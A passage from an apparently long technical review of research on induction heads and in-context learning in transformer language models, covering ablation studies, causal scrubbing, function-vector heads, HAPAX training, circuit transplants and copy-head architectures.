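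In general, the score changes by the extra loss at position 50 minus the extra loss at position 500. The made-up figures below, in nats, show what can follow from this:

| Head removed | Extra loss at 50 | Extra loss at 500 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies from context | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| Helps equally everywhere | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Helps mostly at the start | 0.10 | 0.06 | +0.04 |

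The second head matters most to the model's predictions at both positions, but removing it leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher who reported only the score would miss its effect.

### The 2022 ablations

Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from snapshots of their small models (one to six layers) taken throughout training. They ran more than 50,000 ablations, each on 10,000 pieces of text. In the models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the phase change to the end of training. In these models, then, the score stayed constant after the phase change without a switch to another mechanism.

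They also tested whether removing a head reversed the phase change. For 10,000 tokens, they compared the change in loss during the phase change with the change caused by removing the head. Removing induction heads tended to undo the earlier changes. This is more specific evidence than a fall in the score because it shows which tokens became harder to predict.

Not every head fitted the pattern. In the six-layer model without MLPs, one head formed late in training and was not an induction head, yet the effect of removing it also resembled a reversal of the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head moved the score in the opposite direction from usual. The researchers could not explain either case.

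Ablation is easiest to interpret in models without MLPs. Apart from a rescaling step, the logits in such a model are the sum of terms from the attention heads and a term that depends only on the current token. If attention is held fixed, removing a head subtracts its terms from the sum.

An MLP can combine the outputs of several heads in more complicated ways. It might need a signal from only one of two heads, so that removing either has no effect but removing both destroys the mechanism. Or removing a head might shift the MLP's inputs enough to disrupt it, even if the head played no meaningful part in what the MLP does. For these reasons, Olsson and colleagues considered their ablations only suggestive evidence about whether induction heads are the main mechanism in models with MLPs.

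"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) includes no ablations of its full-scale models because they would have required too much computation. The largest of these models has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the smallest and 50 times as many heads, so testing every head once would take roughly 50,000 times as much computation. The paper's ablations therefore provide no direct evidence about large models.

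### Why removing some heads raised the score

In the small models without MLPs, removing most of the other heads increased the score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model can often predict the same token either from what it learned in training or by copying, not because damaging the model makes it better at using context.

In the article about Michael Jordan, a head may help the model recall from training that "Jordan" often follows "Michael". Removing that head makes the first "Jordan" much harder to predict but later ones only slightly harder, because the model can still copy the name. Early positions contain more first mentions, so the loss rises more there than at later positions, and the score goes up. Copying now reduces the loss by more than before, but only because the model has lost another way to make the same prediction.

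### Replacing attention with a simple rule

Removing a head shows how much the model relies on it, but not what the head does. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this by replacing a head's attention with a simple rule. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood described the results for two-layer models without MLPs. The measure was the share of the head's effect on the loss that the rule recovered:

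share recovered = (loss without the head − loss with the rule) / (loss without the head − loss of the intact model)

If removing a head raises the loss by 0.100 nats, and the rule leaves it 0.035 nats above the intact model's, the rule has recovered 65% of the increase.

Making the previous-token head always attend exactly one position back recovered 99% of the effect. The rule for the induction head was to attend to the first token of the text and to any token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. This recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's effect therefore depended on attention that these rules did not capture. The rules also left the rest of the head unchanged, including output weights that did some approximate matching between tokens of similar meaning.

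Redwood later applied a stricter test, called causal scrubbing, to two induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. The researchers took every input that the simple account of induction treats as irrelevant and replaced it with the corresponding input from an unrelated text. If the account were complete, the loss would not change. They measured the loss only on predictions that followed certain tokens, chosen because induction is often useful after them.

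The simple account recovered 35% of the heads' effect. Testing its three parts separately showed where it failed:

| What the simple account assumes | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Values depend only on the attended token | 90% |
| Keys depend only on the previous-token head | 79% |
| Queries depend only on the current token | 51% |

The heads' queries therefore depended on much more than the current token. The share recovered by the full explanation rose to 62% when the researchers allowed for the average attention of the other first-layer heads, and to 76% when they let queries and keys use the last three tokens. It reached 86% when they also allowed for first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token.

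These results are compatible with the 99% figure because that figure concerns only where the previous-token head attends, whereas causal scrubbing also cut off the other routes that carry information to the induction heads. Its 35% is close to the 28% that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found for the simple circuit on web text. Even in these tiny models, induction heads do something like the textbook operation, but they also use much extra information.

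### Few-shot accuracy and falling loss

To show that few-shot accuracy and falling loss depend on different heads, Yin and Steinhardt first had to find function-vector heads. They shuffled the answers in few-shot prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts for that task. If this made the right answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

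Next, they removed 1 to 20% of each model's heads, starting with those that scored highest as either induction heads or function-vector heads. Removing induction heads initially appeared to harm few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. But the two types are hard to separate. Although few heads rank in the top 2% on both measures, the top function-vector heads in most models score around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing many induction heads therefore also removes some strong function-vector heads.

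The researchers then removed each type of head while keeping the top 2% of the other type. Removing induction heads now reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads did in the larger models, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads only for their attention patterns. They used separate tasks for selection and testing, which reduces this bias but does not remove it. The bias cannot explain why, in the larger models, removing induction heads reduced the fall in loss by position more than removing function-vector heads did.

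In models below 160 million parameters, removing either type affected that fall no more than removing random heads. This seems to conflict with the 2022 ablations, although the methods differ. Yin and Steinhardt removed heads in groups and protected those that scored highly on the other measure. Their smallest model has only 48 heads, so removing 20% of them at random may damage the model enough to hide any difference between types.

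Ablating a finished model cannot show whether few-shot learning needed induction heads earlier in training. In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. Few-shot accuracy started to improve at about the time the induction heads appeared. Induction may therefore be a stage in the development of function-vector heads.

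In October 2026, Kapl and colleagues found the same split in their three models of the 3-billion-parameter class: an ordinary baseline, a depth-grown model and a looped model. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot answers more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads lowered the in-context learning score more.

They also plotted the extra loss up to position 4,096 after removing 9% of the heads, or 51 of the baseline's 576. Beyond the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads added more loss at early positions than removing induction heads, but the extra loss then largely levelled off. The extra loss from removing induction heads kept growing with position. One would expect this if a model can identify the kind of text it is reading fairly early but keeps getting more opportunities to copy.

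In the depth-grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens. In the baseline, function-vector heads remained more important even for those tokens. The baseline resembles the made-up table above in that function-vector heads did more to lower the loss, while induction heads did more to make it fall with position. A large effect on the score therefore doesn't imply a large share of the model's overall predictive ability.

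The comparison has some limits. Kapl and colleagues treat only 12 heads of each type as the strongest, so many of the 51 removed heads may do little induction. In the few-shot test, they replaced head outputs only at the end of the prompt and during the answer, so the model could still use anything the induction heads had contributed while it processed the examples. The test may therefore understate the role of induction heads.

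### MLPs and backup heads

A head can have a high prefix-matching score and still have little effect when removed. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, found top scores of 0.87 to 0.98 in eight small open models, then zeroed the highest-scoring head in each and tested the models on a synthetic copying task, with 24 randomly chosen heads for comparison. Removing this induction head clearly hurt copying in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but the effect was weak or statistically insignificant in the GPT-2 family.

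Removing the MLP in the same layer as an induction head hurt copying about as much as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying measure fell by 2.16 without the MLP and 1.41 without the head. Saldaña Ulloa therefore concludes that induction heads contribute causally to copying, but does not conclude that attention matters more than MLPs.

An MLP cannot find the token to copy, because MLPs cannot move information between positions. It also cannot supply inputs to a head in its own layer, because it runs after the heads or in parallel with them. It might instead prepare information for induction heads in later layers, or help turn a copied token into a prediction. Zeroing an entire MLP is also a much larger intervention than zeroing one head, so some of the damage may have nothing to do with copying.

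Mean ablation would help distinguish these possibilities. In Fittschen and colleagues' model, the first-layer MLP supports copying by adding a constant vector that the previous-token heads use. Zeroing the MLP's output removes this vector, but replacing the output with its average should preserve it. If mean ablation of the MLP in Pythia-70M did much less damage than zeroing, the model would probably depend more on the MLP's constant output than on what the MLP computes from the particular text.

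Backup between heads may explain the weak results in GPT-2. Olsson and colleagues warned that removing heads one at a time can hide their importance when several do similar work. Suppose the right token and 50,000 alternatives start with equal logits, and two induction heads each add 15 to the right token's logit. With only one head, the loss is 0.015 nats, so removing the other appears harmless. Removing both raises the loss to 10.8 nats. This can happen even if neither head changes its behaviour when the other is removed, because one head is enough to make the model nearly certain.

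Later heads may also compensate by attending differently once an earlier head is removed. A pattern-preserving ablation prevents this by holding attention patterns fixed, so comparing it with a full ablation could help measure the compensation. Removing heads in groups leaves fewer backup heads to take over the copying, but larger groups are more likely to include heads with other functions. It is therefore useful to report how the damage grows as more heads are removed.

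### Separate heads for tokens and meanings

Some heads copy whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of head in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built prompts that repeated a sequence of random tokens followed by a multi-token word, such as "waxwing". They then transferred one head's output from this prompt into a prompt without the first copy.

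A head counted as a concept copier if the transfer raised the probability of the word's second token before the model had reached the first. Such a head probably carried the whole word, since heads raised the probability of the second of two random tokens much less. Token copiers raised the probability of the next random token. They tended to attend to the next token, as induction heads do, while concept copiers tended to attend to the end of the word.

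Feucht and colleagues tested the two groups with lists of ten words. After the list, the model had to produce the same words again, or their translations, synonyms or antonyms. Mean ablation in Llama-2-7B gave this result:

| Task | Token copiers removed | Concept copiers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Largely unaffected |
| Copy English words | Largely unaffected | Largely unaffected |
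| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Largely unaffected | Accuracy falls |

The model could still copy English words after either ablation because it could use the other route. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the effects of removing token copiers from Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

With 32 token-copying attention heads removed, the Llama models began to paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied exactly. One rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. An exact-copy test would count this as a failure, although the model had clearly used the earlier text.

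Random tokens have no meaning as a sequence, so the copy drop depends mainly on the token route. Removing token copiers could therefore eliminate most of the drop while leaving the model able to use repeated words and ideas in ordinary text. Feucht and colleagues did not measure loss by position, but doing so after removing each group of heads would show how much each route contributes to the gradual fall in loss on ordinary text.

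The concept-copying heads overlap only partly with the function-vector heads, which matter for few-shot learning. In both Llama models, the same head scored highest on both measures, but the two scores were only weakly correlated across all heads. The two groups also had different effects on translation. Feucht and colleagues transferred the outputs of Llama-2-7B's concept copiers from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, and the model then tended to produce the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Transferring the outputs of function-vector heads between translation prompts instead changed the output language and kept the original meaning.

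These results complicate Olsson and colleagues' suggestion that the heads that copy exact tokens also do the looser kind of copying. Their example was a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that helped with translation. It had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally. Feucht and colleagues also found heads that did some of both, although the two copying scores were not correlated across heads. Some heads may therefore copy in both ways, but a head's performance on random tokens poorly predicts whether it copies meaning.

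## Changing the training or the architecture

To find out what a model would have learned if copying had been easier, or useless, from the start, researchers change the architecture or the training objective and train a new model. Ablation can't answer this question because it only shows what a finished model relies on.

### Keys that include the previous token

The phase change occurs only in models with at least two layers, as one would expect if it depends on induction heads. But one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many other ways. Olsson and colleagues therefore gave one-layer models the one thing an induction head needs from an earlier layer, which is keys that carry information about the previous token. In these "smeared key" models, each head mixes neighbouring keys:

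new key at position j = m × (key at j) + (1 − m) × (key at j − 1)

The head learns its own m, a number between 0 and 1, during training.

Suppose a token's query scores 12 with that token's own key and 0 with any other. At the final b in "a b c a b", the head should attend to c. The new key at c includes the earlier b's key with weight 1 − m, so c scores 12(1 − m), while the two positions that hold b each score 12m. With m = 0.5, all three positions tie and the head splits its attention between them. With m = 0.1, c scores 10.8 and the other two score 1.2, so nearly all the attention goes to c, and a single head can do what the two-layer circuit does.

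If induction heads are the main cause of the phase change, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through it, and deeper ones might do so earlier. If induction heads are only one of several causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results fitted the first prediction, since one-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change and two-layer ones did so earlier than ordinary two-layer models with the same training.

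The researchers presented results for only these two sizes and rated the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain from context, which allows for other mechanisms in bigger models. Smeared keys let a head use the previous token for any purpose, so they might have helped other circuits too.

### Removing the reward for copying

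*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* takes the opposite approach and makes copying useless during training. Its method, HAPAX, is named after the Greek term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model trains on ordinary text, but the loss leaves out every token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. In the article about Michael Jordan, "Jordan" counts towards the loss after the first "Michael" but not after the second. A repeated token still counts if the pair it completes is new.

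The researchers had first tried to suppress induction heads directly. When they penalised prefix-matching attention, the models learned to copy in another way. They also reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3, but a model with 160 million parameters then formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. Training seems to produce some form of copying as long as copying lowers the loss.

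The main experiment compared an ordinary model with a HAPAX model, each with a billion parameters and trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX left 31.7% of those tokens out of the loss. That is about five times the share that Arora and colleagues counted as repeated rare pairs, partly because HAPAX also leaves out common pairs such as "of the".

The copying test used 1,000 sequences of 25 random tokens, each followed by its first 24 tokens again, and the model had to predict the 25th. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. A third model, trained for only 5,000 steps, left out the same number of tokens but chose them at random. The comparison at that step shows that the choice of tokens matters, not just the number:

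| Tokens left out of the loss | Accuracy on random repeats | Loss on held-out text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Tokens that complete a repeated pair | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The HAPAX model's loss on held-out text was 1.09 nats higher than the ordinary model's. If it predicted tokens outside repeated pairs at least as well as the ordinary model did, its average loss on repeated pairs must have been at least 3.4 nats higher.

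HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also penalizes it. Suppose "Michael" has appeared once, followed by "Jordan". If "Jordan" also follows the next "Michael", HAPAX excludes that token from the loss. The token after the second "Michael" therefore counts only when it isn't "Jordan", so copying gives the wrong answer whenever it could affect the loss. The model can lower its loss by finding the earlier continuation and making it less likely.

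The attention heads show signs of this. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model, six made the correct token in a random repeat less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. Only one of the HAPAX model's 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. That head developed gradually instead of suddenly.

### Few-shot learning without strong copying

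The researchers then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks that require the model to produce an answer rather than copy one from the prompt, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. Each prompt contained five examples. Average accuracy was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for HAPAX. The difference was statistically significant on 22 tasks. HAPAX did better on 13 of these and the ordinary model on 9.

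In some of these tasks, the right answer can still appear in the prompt by chance. A sentiment task has only a few possible labels, so one of the five examples often has the same label as the test item. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation with examples that never shared the test item's answer. HAPAX now did better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a significant difference. The table gives accuracy on some of the tasks:

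| Task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer not in prompt | HAPAX, answer not in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 64.6% | 17.4% | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| Past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Spanish to English | 7.0% | 11.7% | 7.0% | 11.7% |
| Average of all 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The score of 26 out of 28 probably overstates how well HAPAX does. Each answer in a few-shot prompt follows the same token, such as a colon, and HAPAX trains the model not to repeat what followed that token earlier. When the researchers exclude the right answer from the examples, avoiding repetition helps the model rule out wrong answers. In a sentiment task with two labels, all five examples then carry the wrong label, so a model that only avoids repetition will tend to choose the right one. Avoiding repetition would also explain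 why HAPAX does so badly on sentiment in the standard test.

The past-tense and translation tasks are better evidence, because their answers rarely recur and excluding those that do changes almost nothing. HAPAX did better on both tasks. Part of its lead may come from not copying wrong answers out of the examples, so the result does not show that HAPAX learns tasks better. But it clearly learned these tasks despite losing most of its copying ability.

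On tasks that require the model to pick a word out of the prompt, however, HAPAX did worse than the ordinary model in all but one of the tasks where the difference was significant. When asked for the first of five listed words, the ordinary model was right 95.6% of the time and HAPAX 17.1%, slightly worse than choosing among the five at random.

The main results come from one training run per method, and accuracy was low on many tasks. Two 2.8-billion-parameter models gave similar results. In the standard test, the ordinary model averaged 23.0% accuracy and HAPAX averaged 25.2%.

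The researchers also trained a stricter version that ignored pairs of similar tokens as well as identical ones, which removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss. Its copying accuracy was 89% below the ordinary model's. It still named 29.1% of capitals correctly, about as many as the ordinary model, but average accuracy over the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%. This version loses so much other training signal that the fall can't be attributed to weaker copying alone.

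With HAPAX, one kind of in-context learning also develops during training without the other. In two further runs with different random seeds, the ordinary model's in-context learning score reached 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then stayed at about 0.42. The HAPAX model's score remained near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning its predictions were worse at token 500 than at token 50. But few-shot accuracy, with the right answer excluded from the examples, began to rise in both models at about the same time, after step 3,000.

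When the researchers calculated the score only from tokens that did not complete a repeated pair, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump. The jump in the usual score therefore comes mostly from copying. But HAPAX still gained from context on these tokens, so not all the benefit of context comes from copying.

### Transplanting the circuit

One way to measure how much an induction circuit lowers a model's loss is to give a new model a working circuit at the start of training. Fittschen and colleagues did this with 127-million-parameter models. They trained a donor model on 100 million words of English, then discarded its vocabulary and the weights tied to it. After training on a further 30 million words with a new vocabulary, the donor had a perplexity of 70.9, compared with 88.4 for a model that started from random weights. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss,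 so the donor's earlier training lowered the loss by 0.22 nats per token.

The researchers then copied parts of the donor into random models. They also did the reverse, replacing the same parts of the donor with random weights:

| Parts | Share of head start gained by a random model | Share kept by the donor without them |
|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% | 30% |
| Two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 15% | 59% |
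| First layer and those six heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |

Together, the first layer and the circuit's six heads gave 79% of the head start, far more than the sum of their separate contributions. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that the parts of an induction head do little on their own. The comparison with random heads matters because the transplant moves 7.7% of the model's weights, and the whole first layer makes up most of that. The circuit's heads added 65 percentage points to the first layer's contribution, compared with 23 for random heads.

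The researchers ruled out the possibility that a transplant might help by carrying over some knowledge of English. To do this, they used the circuit they had written by hand, which relied on only a few statistics measured on the donor. After training on the same 30 million words, the model with this circuit had a perplexity of 70.5 and gained 102% of the donor's head start. The circuit's function was therefore enough to explain the whole advantage at this stage of training.

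The donor's copy loss shows why the first layer matters:

| Change to the donor's first layer | Previous-token head's score | Induction head's score | Copy loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.70 | 6.2 |
| MLP output set to zero | 0.03 | 0.03 | 11.5 |
| MLP output replaced by its average | 1.00 | 0.80 | 7.8 |
| Attention output set to zero | 1.00 | 0.22 | 11.6 |

Replacing the MLP's output with its average left both heads' attention intact, which confirms that their attention depends mainly on the constant vector in that output. The first layer's attention heads pass on a copy of the current token for the induction heads to match. Without the first-layer heads' output, the previous-token head still attended perfectly, but the induction head attended to the right position much less often.

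Replacing the MLP's output with the average made the induction head attend more to the correct token, but it also raised the copy loss by 1.6 nats. A head's prefix-matching score can therefore improve while the model gets worse at copying.

The donor's head start shrank as training continued. Its perplexity was 45% lower than the random model's after 10 million words of the second training stage, about 20% lower after 30 million, and only about 1% lower after 300 million. Most of the early lead disappeared between about 15 and 30 million words, as the random model formed its own induction heads. The circuit was still useful, but it no longer gave the donor an advantage once both models had one.

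At 300 million words, the model with the lowest perplexity came from a donor that was trained on sequences of brackets and formed no induction heads in its first stage. Early induction heads therefore brought no lasting benefit in these small models. This is only weak evidence against the idea that other abilities build on induction heads, because the random model soon formed its own and the researchers measured only perplexity, not few-shot learning.

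### A built-in copy head

Godey and Artzi gave their models a separate component for copying, alongside the usual output layer. This copy head assigns weights to the earlier positions in the text. Its probability for a token is the total weight on the positions that hold that token, so it can only predict tokens that have already appeared.

The model's final prediction mixes the two:

p(token) = (1 − λ) × p(token from the output layer) + λ × p(token from the copy head)

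λ = c × (1 − s)

Here c is the probability that the output layer gives to a special "copy" token, which never appears in real text. The copy head can also put a share s of its weight on a sink, a dummy position that stands for "nothing in the context is worth copying."

Suppose the article has just repeated "Michael", and the output layer gives "Jordan" a probability of 0.1 while the copy head gives it 0.9. With c = 0.6 and s = 0.5, λ is 0.3. The final probability is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, and the loss falls from 2.3 to 1.1 nats. The model learns c, s and the position weights from the ordinary training loss, without explicit supervision on when to copy.

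In Godey and Artzi's test with repeated random blocks, the ordinary models copied worse as the blocks grew. Models with a copy head and full attention in at least some layers predicted the second copy almost perfectly at every block length. But with blocks of 64 tokens, the models with a copy head had only 4 attention heads with an induction score above 0.3, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15.

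These models still use induction to copy. The copy head compares the current position with earlier ones, selects one of them and makes the token there more likely, as an induction head does, but the count of 4 does not include it. The copy head also works from the last layer's vectors, and it can copy random tokens only if earlier attention heads have supplied information about which token came before each position. The result therefore shows that one specialised component can replace many induction heads, but it does not show that induction is unnecessary.

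It also suggests that ordinary models copy badly partly because of their output layer. Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million parameters on sequences that repeat a single symbol, which makes the token to copy trivial to find. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, the ordinary model reached only 34% accuracy, while the model with a copy head solved the task at every vocabulary size tested. They argue that the output layer loses most of the training signal passing back to the rest of the model, because the layer's input vector has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has symbols. The copy head provides a second route for that signal.

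On ordinary text documents of 16,000 tokens, the perplexity of the models with a copy head kept falling with position, to between 6.5 and 7 (1.9 nats). The ordinary models with limited attention levelled off at 10 to 13, or about 2.3 to 2.6 nats. The models used the copy head more later in the document, as expected if copying caused the continuing improvement. But they also predicted tokens better than the ordinary models did when they hardly used the copy head. When the researchers blocked the training signal from the copy head to the rest of the model, most of the benefit disappeared. Much of the lower loss may therefore come from the copy head's effect on how the rest of the model was trained, rather than from copying itself.

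### Copying without full attention

In a transformer with full attention, the model's memory of the text grows with every token, because each head can look back at any earlier position. Many more efficient designs limit this memory. Some keep a running summary of fixed size, and others let each head see only the most recent tokens. Godey and Artzi cite a 2024 study by Jelassi and colleagues and work by Arora and colleagues as evidence that such designs are weak at copying and recall.

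A fixed-size summary cannot store an exact copy of an arbitrarily long random sequence. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits of information, so an exact copy of n tokens requires 15.6 × n bits. A summary made up of 100,000 16-bit numbers could therefore hold at most about 100,000 such tokens. Most copying tests use far fewer, so the practical difficulty is probably in learning to store the tokens and find the right one, not in a lack of capacity.

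Earlier results fit this. Hyena did worse than transformers mainly on repeated rare pairs, and the two Mamba models could copy from random context, though less reliably than transformers.

Sliding-window attention is a milder restriction. In Godey and Artzi's version, each head attends only to the last 256 tokens. Information from further back can still reach the current token through successive layers, but no head can retrieve it directly. The hybrid version combines sliding-window layers with some full-attention layers.

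Godey and Artzi's hidden-number test used texts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The averages below cover all lengths and hiding places:

| Attention | Ordinary model | With copy head |
|---|---|---|
| Full in every layer | 49.7% | 54.8% |
| Full in some layers | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| Last 256 tokens only | 14.3% | 99.4% |

Among the models with a copy head, the most restricted one did best. Its copy head can attend to the whole text, while its sliding-window layers attend to only 256 tokens. The full-attention models probably did worse because most of the texts were longer than the 4,096 tokens they were trained on, and ordinary attention becomes unreliable beyond that length. The sliding-window layers avoid this problem because they never attend that far back.

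In another experiment, Godey and Artzi isolated the copy head more completely. They trained models to answer questions about a set of documents, but blocked the ordinary attention layers from attending to the documents while processing the question and answer, so only the copy head could reach them. With five irrelevant documents in the set, the models kept 90 to 97% of the accuracy they had with full access. Ordinary models that could reach the documents only through their last attention layer did no better than a model with no access to them. A single copying step at the output can therefore retrieve a lot if the model has learned to use it.

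### How defenders of induction heads can reply

These experiments show that a large copy drop does not require many induction heads, and that a model can learn some few-shot tasks while copying badly. These findings count against two simple versions of the case for induction heads, but someone who thinks the heads are central still has several good replies.

One reading is that the original hypothesis was about falling loss, not few-shot accuracy. HAPAX supports the hypothesis on that reading, because taking away the reward for copying removed the jump in the in-context learning score. Smeared keys had already made that jump possible in one-layer models. The smaller gains on tokens outside repeated pairs show that copying does not explain all of the fall in loss, but this is consistent with the claim that it explains most of it.

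Defenders can also point out that HAPAX weakened induction without eliminating it. At the end of training, the model was still about a third as accurate as the ordinary model on random repeats, and it still had one strong prefix-matching head. That may be enough induction to support few-shot learning or the development of later heads. Results from the stricter version only partly address this objection. That model copied much less and could still name capitals, but it did worse on most other tasks, and it is unclear how much of the decline came from losing induction.

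Another defence is to define induction more broadly. Olsson and colleagues found a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that had a prefix-matching score of 0.94 on random tokens but also matched categories. They gave the model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At each colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the same category, even though the words usually differed.

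HAPAX removes the reward for exact repeats but leaves most of the reward for this looser matching. Its success at translation could therefore depend on a kind of induction that the random-token test does not measure. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that heads that copy whole words or concepts developed about as well under HAPAX as in the ordinary model. Feucht and colleagues, who first described these heads, call them a type of induction head and suggest that they may matter more for in-context learning than the heads that copy tokens. Anyone who accepts this reply must give up part of the original claim, because Olsson and colleagues proposed that the same heads do both exact copying and looser matching.

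HAPAX shows that a model can learn few-shot tasks by another route, but it does not show that ordinary models take that route. Removing just the two strongest previous-token heads reduced the ordinary model's accuracy almost to zero, while the HAPAX model was less sensitive to such removals. Ordinary models may therefore depend on part of the induction circuit that HAPAX models learn to do without. But previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word, so this result does not prove that the ordinary model depends on induction itself.

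A more neutral version of HAPAX could leave out both the tokens that copying would predict correctly and those it would predict incorrectly, so that training neither rewarded nor punished exact copying. If few-shot accuracy still rose at the usual point in training while the copy drop stayed small, it would be much harder to argue that the model needed exact-copying induction heads, or that it succeeded because it had learned to avoid repetition.
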